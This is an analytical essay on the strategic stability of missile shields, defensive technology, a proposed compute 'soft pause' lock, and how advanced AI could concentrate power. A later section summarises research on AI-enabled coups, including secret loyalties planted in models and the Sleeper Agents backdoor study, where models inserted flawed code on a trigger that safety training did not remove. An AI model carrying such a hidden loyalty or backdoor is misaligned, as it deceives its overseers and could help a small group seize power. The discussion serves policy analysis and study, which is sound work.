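Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 90 per cent of the other's missiles on the ground. The victim could fire back with only 100. A shield that stops half of incoming missiles would be poor protection against a full attack, since 500 would still land. But it would cut the retaliation after a surprise attack from 100 missiles to 50. A weak shield is therefore most useful to a country that strikes first, so its rival may decide to act long before the shield is finished.

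The numbers change when both countries have equally good shields, because the victim's shield also protects its missiles from the surprise attack.

| Share of missiles a shield stops | Retaliation that lands if only the attacker has a shield | Retaliation that lands if both have one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 244 |
| 50% | 50 | 275 |
| 75% | 25 | 194 |
| 95% | 5 | 48 |

With equal shields, retaliation stays above its original level until each shield stops about 89 per cent of missiles. The most dangerous period is when only one side has a shield.

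The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this danger by agreeing to have almost no shields. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A league that wants shields against small groups can't ban shields altogether, so it has to decide who builds them and when.

### Letting the leading democracies build first

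In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler hoped that cooperating democracies would stay ahead in nanotechnology and use their lead to build shields before anyone could build the weapons. Open debate and divided authority would keep them from abusing the lead. This plan depends on the democracies being ahead, staying ahead long enough to finish, and having rivals who believe they will not attack. Letting rivals inspect the work would make a promise not to attack more believable, but it would also show them how little time they had left to act.

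Such promises are hard to believe. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even share equipment for dairies.

The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Under its Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear materials, but the United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Neither country attacked the other during those years, so such a lead does not always provoke a war. But the Soviet Union had no realistic way to strike American cities then, and a nuclear-armed rival could do so today.

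Gubrud warned, in a paper in the Foresight Institute's archive, that relying on unilateral "peace through strength" put the world on course for another world war. He also thought that even a strong arms control system would be prone to collapse if countries kept threatening one another.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a similar proposal for AI. As Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, describes it in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), the United States would race to a decisive advantage and then force China to accept limits on its computing. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of centralized power. He would rather limit everyone equally, even though that requires much more negotiation.

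### Deploying at the same time

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson propose that all parties deploy a shield together, but they admit that one party might still go first. The missile example suggests that deploying in stages could partly solve this. Suppose both shields stop 50 per cent of missiles and one country secretly improves its own to 75 per cent. Its rival could still land about 138 missiles in retaliation, more than if neither had a shield. Small violations would therefore be tolerable, and inspectors could confirm each stage before the next began. But if the cheating country could reach 90 per cent before anyone noticed, only 55 would land. Stages work when a country needs months to pull ahead and inspectors need only weeks to notice, so they would not work for weapons that can copy themselves in hours.

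Simultaneous deployment also requires the strongest countries to accept a more equal balance. The Foresight Institute paper acknowledges that the United States and China would have to give up considerable military power. It suggests that defence pacts, trade and contacts between scientists could prepare the way, citing British merchants who were losing trade and pressed for peace with the American colonies. The merchants helped to get the Stamp Act repealed in 1766 but could not prevent war nine years later.

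Scientists can restrain themselves without a central authority, but their restraint does not show what their governments are doing. The best example of such restraint began in 1974, when biologists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference the next year. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret programme to use the new genetics in weapons.

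### Spreading defences that cannot attack

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) proposes a gradual route in which people speed up technologies that protect them without strengthening attackers or central authorities. He calls this d/acc, where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He argues that free communities do best where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland. He says that people who are easy to attack face constant danger until someone offers to protect them and then stays in power permanently.

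Buterin divides defence into four categories. Two concern the physical world, one at large scale (such as power and communications) and the other at the scale of biology. The other two concern information, and differ in whether reasonable people agree on who the attacker is. They do in cyber defence, as when a thief empties someone's account, but often don't in what he calls info-defence, as when voters argue over whether a claim is misleading. The table gives one technology for each category.

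| Category | Technology | Deployment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Satellite internet, such as Starlink | About nine million Starlink customers by the end of 2025 | One company controls the service |
| Biological | Cleaner indoor air | American engineers published a standard for reducing airborne infection in 2023 | Most building owners do not have to follow it |
| Cyber | Logins that use a key on the user's device instead of a password | Available for more than 15 billion accounts by late 2024 | Many of those accounts still accept a password |
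| Information | Community Notes, which shows readers' corrections when people who usually disagree both find them useful | Worldwide on X, and on Meta's platforms in the United States since 2025 | Most proposed notes never appear |

The technologies that have spread furthest are those that companies can sell or use to run their services. Clean air, which matters most against a small group with a pathogen, has spread more slowly because the owner who pays for a filter protects many people who don't pay. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that markets often supply too little safety for this reason, and that Buterin had not specified how to change markets.

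Buterin's later essay offers two partial answers. One is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. The other is "deep funding", a way of dividing money among open projects. Jurors answer a small sample of questions about which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models estimate the remaining answers, and those that best match the jurors get the most weight. This may be a better way to divide a budget, but someone still has to provide the money.

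Buterin also imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends without compulsory measures. Air filters are common, and 60 per cent of people wear a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected. If the filters halved transmission and those 60 per cent did not spread the virus at all, each case would lead to a fifth as many new ones (0.5 × 0.4). That would stop a disease that each infected person would otherwise pass to fewer than five others. These measures would not stop measles, or a pathogen designed to spread as easily.

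An air filter threatens nobody by itself, which is the main advantage of this route. But biological defences can make an attack safer for the attacker. A country that had secretly vaccinated its own people could release a pathogen with less to fear. Similarly, some American analysts in the 1970s worried that the Soviet government might be readier to start a nuclear war if it expected fallout shelters to keep its people alive. Balvi, a fund that Buterin helped to start, supports only open-source projects. A league should insist on the same openness and send equipment and vaccines to rivals and friends at the same time.

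*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), a short forum post, doubts that defence can keep up while AI is improving very quickly, because a small lead in intelligence could become a much larger lead in offensive power. It adds that a large group can build everything a small one can, and more. A household, for example, can own a solar panel but could not make one from raw materials. Both objections are reasonable, but neither justifies delaying cleaner air or safer computers. They mean that gradual defence might fail against a state with a decisive lead in AI, even if it worked against most small groups.

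### A pause button in a decentralist programme

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that AI far beyond human ability may be only a few years away and could arrive long before the defences do. He would try liability rules first. If they were not enough, he would support a "soft pause", in which the world could cut its available computing by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years.

In a scheme Buterin describes, every industrial-scale AI machine would contain a secure chip that let it keep running only if it received a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies. He does not name the bodies, but at least one would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the key holders could not stop one country's computers and leave another's running. Consumer devices would be exempt.

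Since all three bodies have to sign, any one of them could start a pause by refusing. If each had an even chance of refusing in a real emergency, there would be a pause 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if two signatures were enough. But requiring all three also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body failed to sign by accident in one week out of 1,000, the chance of an accidental shutdown would be about 14 per cent a year, compared with 0.02 per cent under a two-signature rule. Letting machines run for four weeks on their last signatures would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but a deliberate pause would then take up to four weeks to begin.

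The lock would also have to exist years before anyone needed it, because older machines would not have one. If the world's AI computing tripled every year and nobody retired old machines, locked machines would make up 67 per cent of the total after one year, 89 per cent after two and 99 per cent after four. During a pause, whoever held most of the unlocked machines would have a large advantage. A government that had kept some in secret might use the pause to get ahead, and rivals that suspected this might attack its data centres before it could.

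In 2023 Buterin criticized plans to give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best. The soft pause would give three bodies extreme power, though anyone could see whether they had signed. They could not use the lock to spy on anyone or to favour one country, so it is much less dangerous than general control over AI. But if hospitals and banks depended on these machines, just threatening to withhold a signature could force concessions from governments. The key holders might also judge badly. Buterin blames the World Health Organization for failing for years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

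He calls the pause a temporary stopgap, since in five years a laptop may do what needs a supercomputer today. The pause fits the rest of his programme only if it is temporary. Manufacturers could guarantee this by making each lock switch itself off permanently after a fixed number of years.

### Whether abundance makes cooperation cheaper

Any of these routes would be easier if rivals had less to gain by fighting. Drexler made this case in a 2018 talk, "Paretotopian Goal Alignment", and has developed it in recent essays on AI. He expects advanced AI to make production so cheap that every country could become far richer. Each would then gain much more from the growth than from taking a larger share of it, so even selfish governments would have reason to cooperate.

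Suppose two countries each own half of the world's wealth, and each values every tenfold increase in its own wealth equally. One considers a bid for dominance that would leave it with 90 per cent of the total if it succeeded and 10 per cent if it failed. If the world's wealth stays the same, the bid is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 73 per cent. Now suppose that the world's wealth is about to grow a hundredfold, and that a failed bid would leave the country with a tenth of today's total and no share of the growth. The bid is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 91 per cent.

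But if the loser would still receive a tenth of the enlarged total, the figure falls back to 73 per cent. Abundance therefore discourages a bid for dominance only if fighting would put that abundance at risk. It may also fail to reassure a government that expects its rival to disarm it next month. Such a government might strike first even if peace would have made its country rich, and a richer rival can buy more weapons.

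Abundance would be more useful for paying a league's costs. Rich members could afford to provide clean air and vaccines in poor countries, and to compensate members that gave up a military advantage.

### What companies and governments had promised by late 2026

Some AI developers had already begun to check one another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and published the results that August. In one test of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions, while OpenAI's answered more and made more mistakes. Rivals can therefore learn something useful from testing each other's products. But the models were already on sale, and neither company had committed to further rounds.

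In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

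The American and Chinese governments also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that it will cover the risks and benefits of AI.

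*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports more details, which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave on 10 November. He said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. None of these measures would limit what either country could build.

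| Promise | What it lets others see | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models (2025) | How models already on sale behave | No, and the exercise is over |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Potentially, work the companies have not released | No, each company made a public pledge |
| White House accord | What an outside auditor finds | No, the accord is voluntary |
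| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Testing methods and reports of serious incidents | No, neither country has accepted a penalty for silence |

Some domestic laws do bind AI companies. California, for example, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But neither the American nor the Chinese government can rely on those laws for reassurance about what the other is doing.

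An incident channel can still help prevent an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. During the Middle East war of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were heading towards a damaged American ship. Such a channel works only if someone answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The two countries could make their new channel more dependable by promising to answer within a fixed number of hours and testing it regularly.

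## Checking whether advanced AI concentrates power

The ten members of a league may start out equal but not stay that way. If one member's AI capability doubles every four months and everyone else's doubles every five, the ratio of the leader's capability to each other member's doubles every 20 months. After about 63 months, the leader is stronger than the other nine combined.

In general, if the leader doubles every a months and the other members of a league of n every b months, the leader gains a majority after

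(a × b)/(b − a) × log₂(n − 1) months

| Month | Leader compared with each rival | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | 10% |
| 20 | 2 times | 18% |
| 40 | 4 times | 31% |
| 63 | 9 times | 50% |
| 80 | 16 times | 64% |

The difference in speed could come from the league's own rules. If safety testing stretched each doubling from four months to five, a member that secretly skipped the tests would have a majority in just over five years. But it would have to grow about 59,000-fold in that time, and few things grow that fast for that long.

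### What could slow the leader

The calculation leaves out what rivals learn from the leader. They read its papers, hire its staff, train their models on its products' answers and sometimes steal its software. If the other nine always reach the leader's level after a fixed delay, the leader's share stops growing at a limit given in the table.

| Delay before the others catch up | Leader's share if capability doubles every four months | Leader's share if it doubles every month |
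|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12% | 18% |
| 4 months | 18% | 64% |
| 7 months | 27% | 93% |
| 12 months | 47% | 99.8% |

A delay that is harmless today could therefore become dangerous if AI progress sped up, even though the followers were no slower at copying.

Trade can spread capability too, but it does not always help the weaker party. According to the research institute Epoch AI's essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, one of the two fastest-growing AI developers. The deal gave Anthropic additional computing power equivalent to 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

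The other nine members could also form a coalition. In month 40 they still have 69 per cent of the total, and if pooling their research let them double every four months, as the leader does, the leader would stay at 31 per cent. But if three of them joined the leader instead, the leader's side would have 54 per cent.

Diminishing returns would do the most to limit the concentration of power. Suppose a country's monthly progress depended on the square root of its capability, so a country four times as capable would do research only twice as fast. A leader whose research was 25 per cent more productive would then settle at about 1.6 times each rival's capability, or 15 per cent of the total. If returns increased instead, because better AI made AI research disproportionately faster, even a small lead would keep growing. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

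### How widely AI capability has spread

The top-ranked AI model changes often. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days until February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Counting models somewhat exaggerates the competition between companies, because a company's new model can overtake its own older one, as OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini in December 2024. Some new leaders also beat the previous one by less than the index's margin of error.

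Trailing AI developers have stayed fairly close to the leaders. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the leading closed ones. The gap was six months on a stricter test, and an earlier study found a gap of three months. The true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best systems. In cyber skills the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

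Computing power is much more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They rent much of it to others, so they use less than they own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. But if the two companies began with 20 per cent and quadrupled their computing every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could continue for long, because spending on chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

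Even then there would be two leaders, and the smaller, Anthropic, has been catching up. Its spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

Companies have also begun to report that AI does part of their research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though the company's own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". The system still needed human help on more than half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that it completed successfully. The value of the coding-agent services that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled roughly every month, but this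 measures their use of AI and does not show how much faster they make discoveries.

No company appears close to holding a majority of the world's AI capability, but the United States is far ahead of other countries. The five largest owners of AI computing are all American, and so is every model that has led the index since 2023. A worldwide league would start with that gap between its members, and its first task would be to keep it from growing.

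### Competition that nobody controls

Even if power stays divided, nobody might be able to choose where the world is heading. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have picked. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

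Assadi thinks three things could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination among many actors could do the same by agreement. A strong defensive advantage would let each community ignore its competitors. If competition is certain to take over when all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

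where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who gave the three conditions chances of 20, 40 and 30 per cent would have to put the probability of an evolutionary future at 34 per cent or more (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7).

A successful league would be an example of the second condition, so this argument counts only against weak leagues. Assadi himself suggests that coordination may be a better goal than world government, which could become a tyranny.

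The weakest premise is that competition must win if all three conditions are missing. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage, yet they have not disappeared. He replies that countries can survive such choices while they are rich and while technology changes too quickly for competition to weed out the losers. If growth stopped, competition would have time to weed them out. That worry is reasonable over many centuries, but weaker over the decades for which a league's founders can plan. AI could shorten the time competition needs, since companies can copy and alter software far faster than a society can change its way of life. A company that supervised its AI systems less might win business from more careful rivals within months.

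A defensive advantage may also be temporary. Distance protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands from farming societies until those societies had ships that could reach them.

Assadi also considers whether uneven growth could end the competition by letting one country conquer the rest. By his figures, the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and he suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to 95. The same growth relative to the rest of the world would in fact take it to about 76 per cent, still a large majority. But Britain's rivals copied its methods, and the United States and Germany had overtaken its industry by the First World War. A majority of output also doesn't guarantee control. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP, but its nuclear weapons and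 artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its GDP would suggest.

### Seizing a state with few helpers

How decentralized a league is depends on how widely power is shared within its members, and advanced AI might let a small group take control of one of them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. In August 1991 hardliners detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, too few people might be left to stop a coup by refusing to take part.

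Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways advanced AI could concentrate power. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that openly obey him. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models, which might pass it on to the later models they help to develop. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons.

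The first route depends largely on automated armies that do not exist yet. The second has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The behaviour they planted was far simpler than a hidden plan to overthrow a government, but the result suggests that routine training might miss a secret loyalty. The third route becomes easier the longer others take to catch up.

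AI could also make coups harder if it reliably refused to help with them. Davidson and his co-authors recommend building models to refuse, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best systems so that a president could not use AI that the courts and legislature lacked.

A modest risk in each country adds up across a league. If each of ten members had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of falling to such a group, the chance of at least one takeover within 20 years would be 87 per cent. The other nine could probably contain one captured member if they noticed in time. They would be in much greater danger if six of the ten had bought military AI with the same hidden loyalty from one company. The league would still appear to have ten independent members. Dividing command among several officials, as an earlier section proposed, would not prevent this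 if they all relied on that company's models.

### How Bitcoin and Ethereum became concentrated

The designers of two large blockchains tried to prevent anyone from gaining control of them, so these networks provide some evidence about whether decentralization lasts. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next block of payments, and each miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. Anyone with more than half of the total computing power could reverse their own recent payments and block other people's.

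Miners join pools because they would rarely win a block alone. A miner with one hundred-thousandth of the network's power would win about once every two years, while a pool pays its members a small, steady income. Ethereum replaced mining with staking in 2022. Owners lock up the network's currency, ether, to help confirm transactions, and a group with more than a third of the locked ether could prevent the network from finalizing them. Many owners use a service called Lido, which gives them a token they can trade while their ether stays locked. Lido becomes more attractive as more places accept the token.

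| Date | Network | Largest providers | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Bitcoin | GHash.IO | Just over 50%, briefly |
| Mid-2017 | Bitcoin | Two largest pools together | Under 30% |
| 2023 | Ethereum | Lido | 32% |
| 2025 | Bitcoin | Foundry and AntPool together | 50% |
| Late 2025 | Ethereum | Lido | 25% |

GHash.IO lost its majority quickly. Miners can switch pools within minutes, and many had reason to, because a loss of trust in Bitcoin would have made their equipment less valuable. The pool promised in July 2014 to stay below 40 per cent, and its share kept falling. Lido's token holders voted overwhelmingly in 2022 against limiting its share, which fell later mainly because competitors grew, including exchanges that stake ether for their customers.

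The official shares can hide common control. The Bitcoin developer 0xB10C found that several apparently separate pools were sending their miners the same proposed blocks as AntPool, so AntPool may have influenced far more of the network than its share suggested. Lido is in some ways less concentrated than it looks, because dozens of separate companies run its computers. However, its token holders can vote to change the rules those companies follow.

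Both networks became concentrated for ordinary commercial reasons, without anyone planning to take over. Concentration stayed in check where the people supplying the power could easily withdraw it, as GHash.IO's miners could. Members of a league may not have this check on its leader, because a country that owns its chips and weapons doesn't depend on them for either. A state with most of the world's armed force could also stop its neighbours from leaving.

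### Limits a league could measure and enforce

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) recommends spreading data centres and the parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. That would reduce the risk of one democracy dominating the others, but it would not reassure countries outside the group. A worldwide league could turn the same idea into limits that apply to everyone.

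| What to measure | Possible limit | Who could enforce it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's share of AI computing | Review at 20%, no new chips above one third | Countries that make chips and chip-making machines | A member with better algorithms needs fewer chips |
| Delay before other members catch up | One doubling of the leader's capability | The leader, by selling or sharing access | Some skills are too dangerous to share |
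| Share of members' military AI that comes from one supplier | One third | Each member's purchasing office, with foreign auditors | Different suppliers may use the same underlying model |
| A member's share of the common force | 20% | The other members acting together | They may disagree or act too late |

In the growth calculation at the start of this section, a 20 per cent threshold would give useful warning. The leader reaches it after about 23 months, 40 months before it has a majority. But if the leader doubled every month and the others every 1.25 months, the warning would be only 10 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI compressing a century of technological progress into a decade, a pace at which the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. At that pace, a league that published members' shares once a year would check only once per decade's worth of progress. It should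 measure them at least monthly, and more often if the doubling time shortened.

The limit on computing has two serious problems. The first is that the United States would probably exceed it on the day it came into force, since its five largest cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing. The United States would be very unlikely to agree to give up its chips, but it might accept a freeze on its share in return for inspections of its rivals. Other members would then receive a larger part of new production until the shares were closer.

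The other problem with the limit is that it covers chips but not how well a member uses them. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. A member with a tenth of the world's chips and algorithms two years ahead of the others' could therefore do as much as everyone else could with the other nine-tenths. The league needs regular tests of what members' best systems can do, including unreleased ones.

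Restricting chip supplies is the most practical way to enforce the limit while so few companies can provide them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of those chips. Without using force, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could stop deliveries to a member that exceeded the limit. This would give the two countries unusual power over the league, and it would work only until that member could make its own chips. The league would also need to compensate the companies for lost sales.

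Members could also pay large deposits in advance, which they would lose if they broke the rules. Assadi notes that Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for climate treaties, so that punishing an offender would not depend on its agreeing to pay. A deposit might deter a member from slightly exceeding its quota, but not from breaking the rules if it expected to dominate the world by doing so.

Members would also have to agree on software for counting chips and testing models, and one of them might try to corrupt it. In 2015, entrants in an annual contest for deceptive programming had to write an apparently honest program for checking nuclear warheads. The winner's code passed its tests but could later accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead. A country could have used it to claim it had dismantled weapons it had kept. A similar trick could make a data centre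 look smaller than it was. Each member should therefore write its own version of the counting program and compare the results with the data centre's electricity use, which is harder to disguise.
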